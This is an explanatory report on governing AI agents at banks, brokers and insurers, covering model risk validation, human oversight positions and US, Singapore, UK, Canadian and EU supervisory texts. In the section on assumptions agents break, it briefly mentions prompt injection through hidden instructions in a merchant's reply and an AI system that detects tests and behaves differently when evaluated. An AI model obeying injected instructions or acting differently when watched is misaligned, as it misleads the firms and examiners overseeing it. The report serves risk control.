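# Lifecycle controls for AI agents in financial services: validation, monitoring and human oversight

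## What AI agents are and how banks manage model risk

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools such as databases, payment systems or e-mail. Banks, insurers and brokers are starting to give agents work that ends in an action, such as a refund, a refusal, a filing or a trade. Banks already use model risk management to prevent harm from models that are wrong or used wrongly. That discipline developed around credit scores, pricing formulas and loss forecasts, and much of the work of governing agents is finding out which parts of it apply to them.

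### Scores, chatbots and agents

Credit scoring models are among the simplest a bank uses. They apply a fixed formula to an applicant's income, debts and payment history and return a number, such as a 4% probability of default within twelve months. The same inputs always produce the same number. A loan officer or a lending rule must then turn that number into a decision.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue the text it receives. When a customer asks about a strange card charge, the chatbot explains how disputes work. If the explanation is wrong, the harm comes from what the customer does next.

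An agent starts from the same kind of language model, called its base model, which the firm usually buys from a provider. The difference is the software around the model, which supplies a goal, instructions and a list of tools. A tool is any function the base model may call, such as a database query, a payment instruction or an outgoing e-mail. When the base model outputs a request to use a tool, ordinary code executes the request, adds the result to the text and passes everything back to the model. This cycle repeats until the base model signals that it has finished or a limit stops it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) similarly describes an agent as a model in a loop with tools that acts over many steps with limited or deferred human review. Nagaraj and Lee work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity.

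A hypothetical bank uses an agent to handle card disputes. A customer writes that she does not recognise a $180 charge. The agent looks up the transaction, finds that the merchant trades under a second name, checks whether she has bought there before, and then explains the charge, credits her account or refuses the claim. A run is one attempt at one such case, from the first input to the last action. The base model chose to check the merchant's name based on the result of the transaction lookup, and nobody had specified that step in advance.

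### Agents in financial firms in late 2026

The closest real counterpart to that agent is at BMO, a Canadian bank. On 6 November 2026, BMO announced AI Agent Assist, which helps resolve credit-card transaction issues and is used by employees, according to PYMNTS's *BMO Turns to Agentic AI to Resolve Card Issues* (2026). PYMNTS's *BMO Touts Agentic Card Servicing as Income Climbs 10%* (2026) reports that less than a month later, BMO's executives were presenting agentic card servicing alongside the bank's results. BNY and DBS also use agents in the back office. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) describes a fund manager in Hong Kong who e-mails BNY at two in the morning, New York time, about a transfer that has not settled. An agent can read the message and pull the records, though BNY limits what it can do on its own.

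Other examples show how loosely firms use the word "agent". UBS reported in its third-quarter results in October 2026 that staff use more than 12,700 personal AI agents in their daily work (PYMNTS, *UBS Employees Run 12,700 AI Agents as Bank Automation Accelerates*, 2026). The figure doesn't show how many of them can act on anything. At Bank of America, more than 18,000 customer service staff work with EricaAssist, which *Bank of America adds AI to EricaAssist for faster calls* (Bacudo, 2026) describes as a "human-assisted AI agent". It summarises why a client is calling, gathers information and suggests next steps, and the employee does the rest. The bank says it has cut the average call by nearly a minute. BMO's Aura, launched in 2026, drafts the commercial credit assessments that underwriters used to write by hand. BMO's *Stories of innovation* calls Aura an agent in one sentence and a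 "GenAI powered assistant" in the next.

Global Finance's *AI In Finance* quotes a warning about the "fine line" between true agentic AI and simple agents or robotic process automation (scripts that repeat fixed steps). It then presents BBVA Peru's Blue Buddy, which finds answers in product manuals and regulations, as a genuine example of agentic AI. Blue Buddy may well choose its own searches, which would bring it inside the definition above, but a wrong answer from it does not change any account. For control purposes, the label matters less than whether a system picks its own steps and whether those steps change anything outside it.

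Adoption figures deserve the same caution. In an American Banker survey of banking leaders, reported in EMARKETER's *Banks need a plan for agentic AI*, 18% said their bank was actively deploying agentic AI and 33% said it was running pilots. A vendor, SoundHound AI, commissioned the survey, so the low deployment figure is more telling than the 70% who expect a significant or game-changing impact. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) cites a far higher share, 63% of financial firms, for deployment of generative AI of any kind. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises taking adoption claims "with a pinch of salt" because the industry has neither a clear definition of an agent nor a way to gauge the return. The better-described cases show only that banks do run agents, mostly inside the firm, and that in the clearest examples (Agent Assist, EricaAssist, Aura)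 the output goes to an employee rather than directly to the customer.

A bank controls and is responsible for everything about its own agent, from the instructions to the last payment, but with a customer's agent it controls only access. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that in October 2026 four of the largest US banks set the same limit on that access, allowing an outside agent to see a customer's account but not to move money on its own.

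### Model risk management since SR 11-7

In May 2000 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidance on model risk that concentrated on validation, the critical examination of whether a model is fit for its intended use. On 4 April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve expanded the guidance to cover the whole life of a model. Bankers call the 2011 guidance SR 11-7, after the number on its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The attachment, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), contains the detail. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's shorter *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7. It keeps the main ideas of SR 11-7 but excludes generative and agentic AI.

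Under the 2011 definition, a model is a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on those estimates. It can arise because the model contains errors or because the bank misuses a sound model, for instance by applying a score built on salaried borrowers to people who run their own businesses.

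A bank that follows the guidance starts work on a new credit score by writing down its purpose. Developers choose the data and variables, record their reasons and test the score on ordinary and extreme inputs. People who did not build the score and have no stake in the result then validate it. If they find serious deficiencies, the bank withholds the score or allows it only under tight limits. Once lending staff use the score, the bank monitors it, reviews it at least once a year and validates any material change before it takes effect. The bank retires the score when a better one replaces it.

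A bank tracks models through these stages in an inventory, a firm-wide list of models in development, in use and recently retired. For the credit score, the entry would give its purpose, the products it covers, restrictions on its use, the sources of its inputs, the people responsible, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid. Each variant that needs separate validation gets its own entry.

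Validation can become a paperwork exercise, so the Federal Reserve and OCC called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the incentive to find flaws, the competence to see them and the influence to get the model changed. Suppose a validator notices that the credit score was trained only on applicants the bank had accepted, so nobody knows how it performs on the kind of applicant the bank used to reject. She needs statistical training to spot this, pay that does not depend on the launch date, and enough standing to make the head of lending wait. The agencies proposed judging influence by a record of cases in which validation changed a model or its use. They were wary of leaving challenge to the business, because users seldom question results that favour them, such as a score that lets a lending manager approve more loans.

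Validation has three parts. The first, a review of conceptual soundness, examines how the model was designed and built. For the credit score, validators ask why each variable is included, whether the data resemble the bank's own applicants, and what happens when an input shifts slightly. If a 1% rise in income moves the default estimate from 4% to 9%, something in the model is unstable.

Outcomes analysis compares what the model predicted with what happened. If a bank lends to 1,000 people and the score gives each a 4% chance of default, it should expect about 40 defaults. If the defaults are independent of one another, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 6.2, so the count would fall between 28 and 52 in about 95 out of 100 such portfolios. Seventy defaults would need an explanation. The score may be wrong, or a recession may have hit all the borrowers at once, in which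 case the defaults were not independent and the range was too narrow. Back-testing is the strict version of this comparison. It uses data from a period that was not used to build the model and that matches the forecast horizon. A twelve-month forecast therefore takes twelve months to check, and banks watch for early signs, such as missed first payments, in the meantime.

In ongoing monitoring, the bank checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. It verifies that inputs arrive complete and that nobody has altered the code without approval. It benchmarks the score against another source, such as a credit bureau's data. It also counts overrides, the cases in which a loan officer sets the score aside. Frequent overrides, or overrides that regularly outperform the score, suggest that the model needs rebuilding.

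### The assumptions an agent breaks

On a strict reading, SR 11-7's definition of a model would not have covered the card-dispute agent, because a refund is not a quantitative estimate. The agencies added, however, that approaches outside the definition also need rigorous control. Nagaraj and Lee take the broader view that agents are models whose outputs drive consequential decisions, which makes model risk management the right framework, though it fits only in part.

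Agents built on language models are a poor fit for model validation partly because they are non-deterministic. A language model produces text by drawing each next fragment from a set of probabilities, so an agent given the same dispute twice can take different steps and reach different results. A single correct run on a test case therefore shows that the agent can get the case right, but not how often it does. Sensitivity analysis is also harder. If a validator changes one word in the customer's complaint and the refund becomes a refusal, either the word or chance may be responsible, and she has to run both versions many times to tell which.

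The agent also chooses its own steps, so a validator cannot read its path through a dispute in advance, as she could read a scoring formula. Beforehand, she can review only the instructions, tools and limits. Longer runs also create more chances for error. Nagaraj and Lee write the probability of a harmful action as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance of harm at one step and T is the number of steps. If the chance is one in a thousand per step, a twelve-step run goes wrong about 1.2% of the time. The formula treats every step as equally risky, although in a real dispute sending money is much riskier than looking up a transaction. It still shows why an agent that is reliable at each step can be less reliable over a whole case.

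The biggest change is that an agent acts. When a model gets a credit score wrong, there is usually time, and often a person, to catch the error before it causes a loss. Nagaraj and Lee adapt the standard formula for credit losses to reflect this difference. The expected loss on a loan is the probability of default, times the share of the money lost, times the amount outstanding, so a 4% chance of losing 60% of $10,000 gives an expected loss of $240. Their agent version multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its reach, and severity falls as the firm gets better at detecting and undoing the harm. If the invented bank catches 80% of its wrong refunds and can recover half the money in those cases, it undoes 40% of the harm. If the money has gone to a fraudster abroad and can't be recovered, the bank undoes none of the harm even if it catches every case. Nagaraj and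 Lee propose the formula as a structure and have not calibrated it, and how to estimate its quantities for a working agent remains an open problem. They also warn that the factors move together, so multiplying their separate averages can understate the risk.

Attackers are one reason the factors move together. People who send text to an agent may study it in order to defeat it, for example by hiding instructions in a merchant's reply (prompt injection), whereas borrowers as a group do not study a bank's default model this way. Past error rates don't limit what a new attack can achieve. Nagaraj and Lee add that a system able to detect a test may behave differently in the test than in use, which validators of credit scores never had to consider.

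Last, an agent can change without any action by the bank. The 2011 guidance expected banks to let only approved parties alter a model's code and to log every change. Banks do not have that control over a provider's updates to its base model, and the consultancy Deloitte notes that banks using third-party agents often cannot see these updates or how the agent's memory and tool use work. Banks already had to validate their own use of vendor models, and to rely more on testing from the outside when the vendor kept the code secret. But if a bank runs thirty agents on one base model, a single update may change all of them at once.

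Kurshan and colleagues conclude from problems like these that existing frameworks, with their static models and one-time validation, are inadequate. This is unfair to SR 11-7, in which the agencies asked for continuing validation and for fresh validation after material changes. The criticism applies better to practice, since the same paper reports that traditional institutions often still depend on manual periodic reviews, and an annual review helps little when an agent changes between reviews. The paper's description of systems that learn continuously also needs qualifying, because a base model's parameters ordinarily stay fixed between the provider's releases. Most day-to-day variation comes from chance, the material in each case and whatever the agent has stored in memory.

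In Nagaraj and Lee's comparison, the inventory, the review of conceptual soundness, and the separation of builders, risk staff and auditors carry over from model risk management to AI agents. Effective challenge and ongoing monitoring carry over in part. Capital does not carry over, because a bank's reserves can cover loan losses but cannot recover a customer's data once an agent has sent it to a stranger.

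### Three positions for a person

A credit score went to someone who could override it, so the person's role was rarely in doubt. A firm that uses an agent has to decide where to put people in the process, and there are three possible positions.

Approval before action means that a person must approve the agent's output before anyone uses it, or the agent's action before it takes effect. Firms often call this human-in-the-loop. At the invented bank, the agent prepares the $180 credit and a disputes specialist releases it.

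Live supervision, or human-on-the-loop, means that a person watches the agent at work and has the authority and the practical ability to stop it. The practical ability is harder to ensure. A supervisor who is authorized to press a stop button may still be unable to act in time if she has forty disputes on her screen and each run lasts nine seconds.

In after-the-fact review, the agent finishes its work before a person checks all or a sample of its actions and corrects the wrong ones. This may be enough if the agent explains a charge incorrectly, since the bank can write to the customer again the next day.

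Many systems combine the positions, with approval for large credits and review of a sample of small ones. Kurshan and colleagues would set the mix by risk, with human approval, fixed rules or supervisory control in high-risk, adversarial or client-facing settings, and more autonomy for low-risk work inside the firm. Irreversible actions also call for stricter control. Nagaraj and Lee prove that no amount of detection or repair can substitute for preventing irreversible harm, assuming that review cannot intercept the action that causes it. That assumption always holds for review after the fact, and it holds for live supervision when the agent acts faster than the supervisor can respond. Only approval before action lets a person intercept every irreversible action, provided that she actually examines what she approves.

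## Which supervisory rules apply to agents

Most of what financial supervisors have written about AI agents is guidance, not law. A law or regulation binds a firm, and an agency or court can penalise a breach. Guidance describes what a supervisor considers good practice, and its weight depends on what the supervisor does when a firm ignores it. Supervisors also write material for their examiners, which places no duty on firms but affects what examiners ask them. In the United States, the guidance on model risk does not cover agents, and the fullest official text about banks' agents is a framework for examiners. Singapore and Canada cover agents through guidance on AI or on models in general. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply to an agent only if it does a job on the Act's list.

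### Laws that apply to the work itself

A bank that hands a task to an agent keeps every legal duty attached to that task. Suppose the $180 charge is on a credit card and the customer disputes it in writing within 60 days of the statement. Under Regulation Z, the US rule on consumer credit, the bank must acknowledge her letter within 30 days, unless it has already resolved the dispute, and must resolve it within two billing cycles and at most 90 days. It can refuse the claim only after a reasonable investigation, and it must explain its reasons. If the agent refuses her claim without looking up the merchant, the bank may be in breach, regardless of who built the base model.

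The OCC takes the same view, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). AI does not change a bank's legal obligations and may help the bank meet them. But an agent's speed, opacity and capacity to act can make it harder for the bank to see how a requirement applies, explain an outcome or notice a breach. For example, an agent that refuses claims too readily can repeat the mistake across every dispute that arrives overnight, whereas a human specialist would make it a few dozen times a day and a colleague may notice.

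### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13.

The agencies narrowed the definition of a model. In the Federal Reserve's letter, a model must still use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, but it must now be "complex", and mathematical theory no longer counts as a basis for it. The agencies also exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and rule-based software that always gives the same result and has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

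The card-dispute agent falls outside this definition, as it did on a strict reading of the old one. A footnote explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance, on the ground that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, such as a machine-learning credit score.

Some components around an agent remain in scope despite the exclusion. Suppose the card-dispute agent consults a fraud score before it pays a credit. The score comes from an ordinary statistical model, which the guidance still covers. The fixed rule that blocks credits above a limit is out of scope because it is deterministic, and the base model is out of scope because of the footnote. If the agent treats a high fraud score as proof that the customer is lying, it is misusing a model that the guidance covers. The bank's model risk staff therefore have a reason to examine how the agent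 uses the score, even though SR 26-2 does not call for them to validate the agent.

According to the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any tool or system that the guidance does not cover. The agencies did not exempt agents from controls, but they left the choice of controls to the bank and named no test, document or frequency of review.

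The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. A smaller bank may still find it relevant if its models are unusually widespread or complex, or if its activities go beyond traditional community banking. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that issues the guidance to national banks, describes it as applicable to all community banks within those limits. It also cites the OCC's 2025 statement that community banks did not have to validate their models every year. The threshold does not affect agents, since the footnote excludes them at banks of every size.

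The guidance also has little legal force. The agencies state that it contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because the agencies have had regulations since 2021 under which guidance lacks the force of law. They can also still act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" (the general US standard for imprudent banking) that result from poor management of model risk.

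If the invented bank launched its dispute agent with no independent validation, an examiner cannot cite SR 26-2 against the bank. She can act if the agent refused valid claims in breach of Regulation Z, or if the bank let it move money with so little control that the practice was unsafe. Either finding requires more evidence than a missing validation report, and she may not have that evidence until customers have lost money.

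The OCC rescinded the 2011 text along with the model risk booklet in its handbook for examiners, its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. In the same bulletin, it said the agencies planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information on model risk management, with particular attention to banks' use of generative and agentic AI. A request for information only collects comments, so it would not by itself give banks a standard to follow.

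### What OCC examiners may ask about an agent

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examining how banks use AI. The OCC now calls AI "super intelligence", after an executive order published the previous month. It presents the framework as support for examiners who evaluate AI in a bank's normal business, including credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The OCC says the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic AI, since the April guidance already covers other AI.

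The OCC wrote its supervisory framework for bank examiners, not banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess their own AI or how they manage its risks, and the framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards. Morrison Foerster points out that it nevertheless shows what examiners may consider. National banks therefore have good reason to read it.

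The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. The questions in the last column of the table below apply each pillar to the invented bank. Human control and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars.

| Pillar | Components | A question about the card-dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which actions may the agent take, and who may start a run? |
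| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What does a customer lose if the agent wrongly refuses her claim? |
| Control | Approval before action and live supervision; cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; data governance; model risk management | What stops the agent from paying a credit to a fraudster? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; approval before action and live supervision; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Which executive answers for the agent, and what does she see each month? |
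| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Could staff handle tomorrow's disputes if the bank switched the agent off tonight? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What evidence shows that the limit on credits still works? |

Across all sixteen components, the bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. The OCC would let a bank classify a use case by its consequences, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. By that reasoning, a simple script that releases refunds may need tighter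 control than BMO's Aura, which drafts credit assessments for underwriters. The OCC attaches illustrative risk tiers based on the same idea.

Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. If the dispute agent pays the wrong person, the loss falls under operational risk, and if it unlawfully refuses a claim, that falls under compliance risk. The bank should manage both as it already manages such risks. A bank's board may set a risk appetite for AI, meaning how much AI risk it will accept, but the OCC does not require one.

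Model risk management is one of the framework's sixteen components, although in April the agencies had not applied its principles to agents. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC told examiners in November that some of those principles may be instructive for developing, using, validating and monitoring AI systems. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to the potential consequences, the pace of change, the system's non-determinism, and its reliance on models that a third party supplies or continuously updates. Much the same difficulties made agents a poor fit for the old guidance. A national bank that continued validating its agents after April, with changes to suit them, will find little in the framework unexpected.

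The OCC phrased nearly every consideration with "may" or "could". For instance, before deployment a bank may document what the agent is for, what it is not for, which data it can reach, which actions it can take and when a person must review or suspend it. This is a usable list of subjects, but the OCC does not specify how much is enough. It says only that the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is.

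Another limit is that the framework guides only OCC examiners, who supervise national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. A state-chartered bank is supervised by its state and by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, so the OCC's list is less useful for predicting its next examination. The OCC also expects to revise the list regularly as the technology changes, so a bank that builds its controls around the November version will have to check them against later ones.

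### US brokers and insurers

Brokers in the United States answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that writes and enforces rules under federal oversight. SR 26-2 and the OCC's framework do not apply to them. FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, discusses AI agents in its material on generative AI. It lists risks such as agents acting without human approval, exceeding the authority the user intended, taking steps that nobody can later trace, and lacking the specialist knowledge the task needs. It suggests that firms consider monitoring an agent's access to systems and data, deciding where a person should be involved, recording the agent's actions and restricting what it can do.

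The report itself adds no obligations, but FINRA's rules bind its members whatever technology they use. A broker must supervise its business, keep records and communicate fairly with customers. If an agent sends a client a misleading message about a fund, FINRA can act under its ordinary rule on communications. A broker's position is therefore clearer than a bank's in one respect, because its duty to supervise is an enforceable rule that covers an agent's work.

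State regulators are the main supervisors of insurers. Many have adopted a model bulletin that their national association issued in December 2023. Under it, insurers should maintain a written programme for governing AI. The bulletin predates most agents but applies to AI that makes or supports decisions about consumers.

### Singapore's guidelines for all AI

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which is both central bank and financial supervisor, took the opposite course to the US agencies on scope. On 7 October 2026 it issued guidelines on AI risk management that apply to every financial institution and every form of AI. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports four expectations:

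- The board and senior management oversee AI risk, with clear accountability, a risk appetite and policies.
- The firm identifies, assesses and manages the risks across the AI life cycle.
- It manages the risks of AI that it gets from third parties.
- It applies all of this in proportion to its risks.

Supervisory rules cover agents through their broad scope rather than through separate provisions. The draft guidelines that MAS published in November 2025 covered generative AI and emerging AI agents, according to MLex's *Singapore proposes AI risk management guidelines for financial institutions* (2025). They set expectations for firm-wide AI inventories, risk assessments, and controls from data management to testing and human oversight. Under such guidelines, the invented bank would list its dispute agent in the same inventory as its credit score, whether or not anyone called the agent a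 model.

Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that the guidelines take effect on 7 October 2027 and that firms can phase them in. According to Tan, firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 from that date and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. MAS originally proposed a single 12-month transition, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, so firms gained an extra year for the later sections.

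MAS guidelines are not law, and MAS issues binding requirements through other instruments, such as notices. A firm that departs from a guideline commits no offence and faces no civil penalty, but MAS can take the departure into account when it assesses the firm's risk. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* describes the draft as less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but containing detailed controls that firms "must adopt". The law does not require firms to adopt them, but Singapore banks are likely to do so because few want their supervisor to rate them as riskier. US banks face no such pressure from SR 26-2, because the agencies have said they will not criticise non-compliance.

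Under MAS guidelines, firms are accountable for the AI in the services they deliver even when a third party developed, operates or provides it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). If a provider's update to its base model made a Singapore bank's dispute agent refuse valid claims, the bank could not avoid responsibility by blaming the provider.

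More detailed advice on agents exists, but none of it is binding. In March 2026, MAS published a risk management toolkit written by a consortium of financial institutions and other firms. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) reports that the toolkit includes a practical handbook and covers agentic AI. A white paper on checking an agent's actions before they take effect followed in July (Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026)). MAS has not decided what further guidance to give on agents. Tan reports that it plans to ask the industry in 2027 what would be useful.

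### The United Kingdom and Canada

The UK and Canada treat agents as a matter of model risk, as the United States did before April, but they define a model more broadly. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published Supervisory Statement SS1/23 in May 2023. It took effect a year later, and the PRA amended it in April 2026. It applies to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It does not apply to insurers.

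SS1/23 defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into output, both of which can be qualitative. A language model is a statistical method, a customer's letter is qualitative input and a refusal is qualitative output. The card-dispute agent would therefore fit this definition much better than the US one, which requires a quantitative estimate. The SS1/23 definition leaves open whether the model includes the tools and instructions around the base model. A bank could argue that these are ordinary software, but that argument would be weak in practice, because the base model can affect a customer's account only through the surrounding software.

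A supervisory statement sets out expectations and is not a rule. The PRA strengthens this one by expecting each firm to make a senior manager responsible for its model risk framework. UK law holds such managers personally accountable for their areas, so a named executive can be held responsible for failures in validation.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, whereas the 2017 version covered only deposit-taking institutions. OSFI's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods and requires only that the model process input data to generate results, so an agent easily qualifies. Like the PRA's statement, E-23 is guidance, and OSFI assesses institutions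 against its guidelines when it supervises them.

These differences can be awkward for a cross-border group such as BMO. From May 2027, OSFI will expect BMO to manage AI systems such as Agent Assist as models under E-23. BMO also owns a national bank in the United States. If that bank ran the same agent, US model guidance would exclude the agent, but OCC examiners would still have their list of sixteen subjects. Such a group would probably find it cheapest to apply the stricter text everywhere.

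### The EU's AI Act

Like Regulation Z and FINRA's rules, but unlike everything else above, the AI Act is binding law, and it applies directly in every member state. It classifies AI systems by use and treats two uses in finance as high-risk: assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The high-risk list does not include car insurance, home insurance or lending to companies, so an assistant like Aura would not count as high-risk as long as the borrowers were companies.

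The Act has no separate class for agents, but its definition of an AI system includes them because it covers systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy and produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions. An agent that decides consumer loan applications is high-risk because, like a credit score used for that purpose, it evaluates the customer's creditworthiness. The card-dispute agent is most likely not high-risk, since it judges a transaction instead. If it writes to customers directly, the Act's transparency duty requires that they be able to tell they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

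High-risk systems are subject to duties on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Most of these duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system and puts it into use under their own name. A bank that builds a consumer-lending agent on a bought base model will usually be the provider of that agent, so it cannot leave these duties to the company that trained the base model. Financial institutions can meet some of the duties through the internal governance that EU financial law already requires. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

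The original text applied these duties from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for credit scoring and insurance to 2 December 2027. The extra time is especially useful for agents because the technical standards meant to explain how to comply were late, and their drafters began with simpler systems in mind.

| Text | Scope | Treatment of agents | Force | Date |
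|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 / OCC Bulletin 2026-13 (US) | Models at banks, mainly those above $30 billion in assets | Excludes them and leaves controls to the bank | Guidance; no criticism for non-compliance | 17 April 2026 |
| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 (US) | AI at banks under OCC supervision | Main subject, with generative AI | Resource for examiners; no new expectations for banks | 4 November 2026 |
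| FINRA 2026 oversight report (US) | Brokers | Lists risks and possible controls | Report not binding; FINRA's underlying rules bind | December 2025 |
| MAS guidelines (Singapore) | All financial institutions, all AI | Includes them; consultation on more guidance in 2027 | Guidance that can affect MAS's view of a firm | Issued 7 October 2026; effective 7 October 2027, with some sections due by 7 October 2028 |
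| SS1/23 (UK) | Banks and similar firms with permission to use internal capital models | Broad model definition can include them | Supervisory expectation | Effective May 2024; amended April 2026 |
| E-23 (Canada) | All federally regulated financial institutions | Model definition includes AI | Supervisory expectation | Effective 1 May 2027 |
| AI Act (EU) | AI in general; high-risk duties for consumer credit and for life and health insurance | No separate class; depends on the job | Binding law with fines | High-risk duties originally from 2 August 2026; 2 December 2027 under the Digital Omnibus |

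### The dispute over the US exclusion

The agencies left agents out of SR 26-2. Defenders and critics of that decision disagree about what a bank does when it has no guidance.

Defenders first argue that agents fit the old framework poorly. Outcomes analysis, for example, compares a predicted number with the actual result, but a refund has no predicted number. If a bank validates its dispute agent through a process built for credit scores, its validators may spend weeks on documents without learning much about whether the agent pays the right people. Low-risk tools are also delayed, because an assistant that drafts internal memos has to wait in the same queue as a model that sets loan prices. SR 11-7 allowed proportionate treatment, but a cautious bank had good reason to treat the guidance as a rule, since its examiners would read the same text.

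The pace of the technology is another reason for restraint. The 2011 guidance lasted fifteen years, but had the April 2026 guidance covered agents in detail, it might have needed revision within months. Outdated test requirements can do harm if banks keep running those tests instead of better ones. In announcing the April guidance, the OCC (2026) also linked it to a continuing effort to "reduce unnecessary burden" and to examine banks according to their risks.

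Critics say banks have lost the old framework and received nothing in its place. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that the agencies left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, on their own. Two careful banks could follow the footnote's advice to rely on their own governance and end up with very different controls. One might have a person approve every refund, while the other reviews a sample a week later. Neither would learn what its examiner thought until the examination. On this view, uncertainty also slows sensible use, because a cautious bank that cannot tell what is acceptable will wait.

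The article also cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard insurance policies left significant gaps in cover. The growth figure is high partly because there was very little generative AI to sue over in 2021, and it is not specific to banks or agents. The insurance finding is more useful, because a bank that relies on its own judgement about an agent may also have to bear the loss when that judgement is wrong.

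Those who defend excluding agents are right that the old framework fitted them badly, but that is a reason to adapt it, not to leave agents out. Nagaraj and Lee found that several parts of it carry over to agents. The OCC conceded much of this in November when it put model risk management back among its sixteen components. MAS faced the same fast-moving technology and chose to include agents under general principles first and consult on details later. That shows inclusion was possible, but not yet that it works well, because Singapore's guidelines have not taken effect and nobody can measure their cost.

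The critics' case was strongest between 17 April and 4 November, when the footnote was almost all that US banks had from the agencies on governing agents. The OCC's framework has since given national banks sixteen components to address, but no standard for judging whether they have done enough on each. If one bank tests its dispute agent on 200 past cases and another uses 5,000, both can say they have addressed the testing component, and the framework contains no figure that an examiner could use to distinguish them. Because the framework is not binding, an examiner cannot fault a bank merely for skipping a component, nor can a bank rule out criticism by showing that it covered all sixteen.

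A US bank therefore has to set its own standard for each agent and be able to defend it. The most useful document it can show an examiner is a pre-launch record of what the agent was allowed to do, what could go wrong and why the bank thought its controls were sufficient.

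## Recording what an agent may do and rating its risk

Before a bank can write such a record, it has to decide whether to keep one inventory entry for each base model, each agent, or each job it gives an agent.

### Base model, agent or use case

The record in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes one deployment of an agent: a base-model version with particular instructions, tools, credentials and hosting, under a named owner, at a stated time. An entry for the base model alone would cover too much. If thirty agents share a base model, some may only search a manual while others pay customers. An entry for the agent as a piece of software would also be too broad. Hsu and colleagues point out that the same product carries a different risk in a closed test environment with read-only access than it does with credentials for live systems.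 The paper is a working draft from a group around MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, and Hsu is a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency.

The inventory therefore needs one entry for each use case, which is one defined job given to an agent in one business setting, with its own limits and owner. If the invented bank also wanted its dispute agent to recover money from merchants' banks (chargebacks), it would write a second entry even if no code changed. The base model also needs its own entry so that the bank can find every use case that runs on it when the provider releases an update.

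This becomes impractical where staff build their own agents. BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its Eliza platform. Hsu and colleagues propose giving the platform its own record, which states limits that software enforces on every agent built there, such as a maximum degree of autonomy and a closed list of tools. Each agent's entry can then be short and refer to those limits. The drawback is that if one agent gets past the limits, the platform's record is void, and so is every entry that relies on it.

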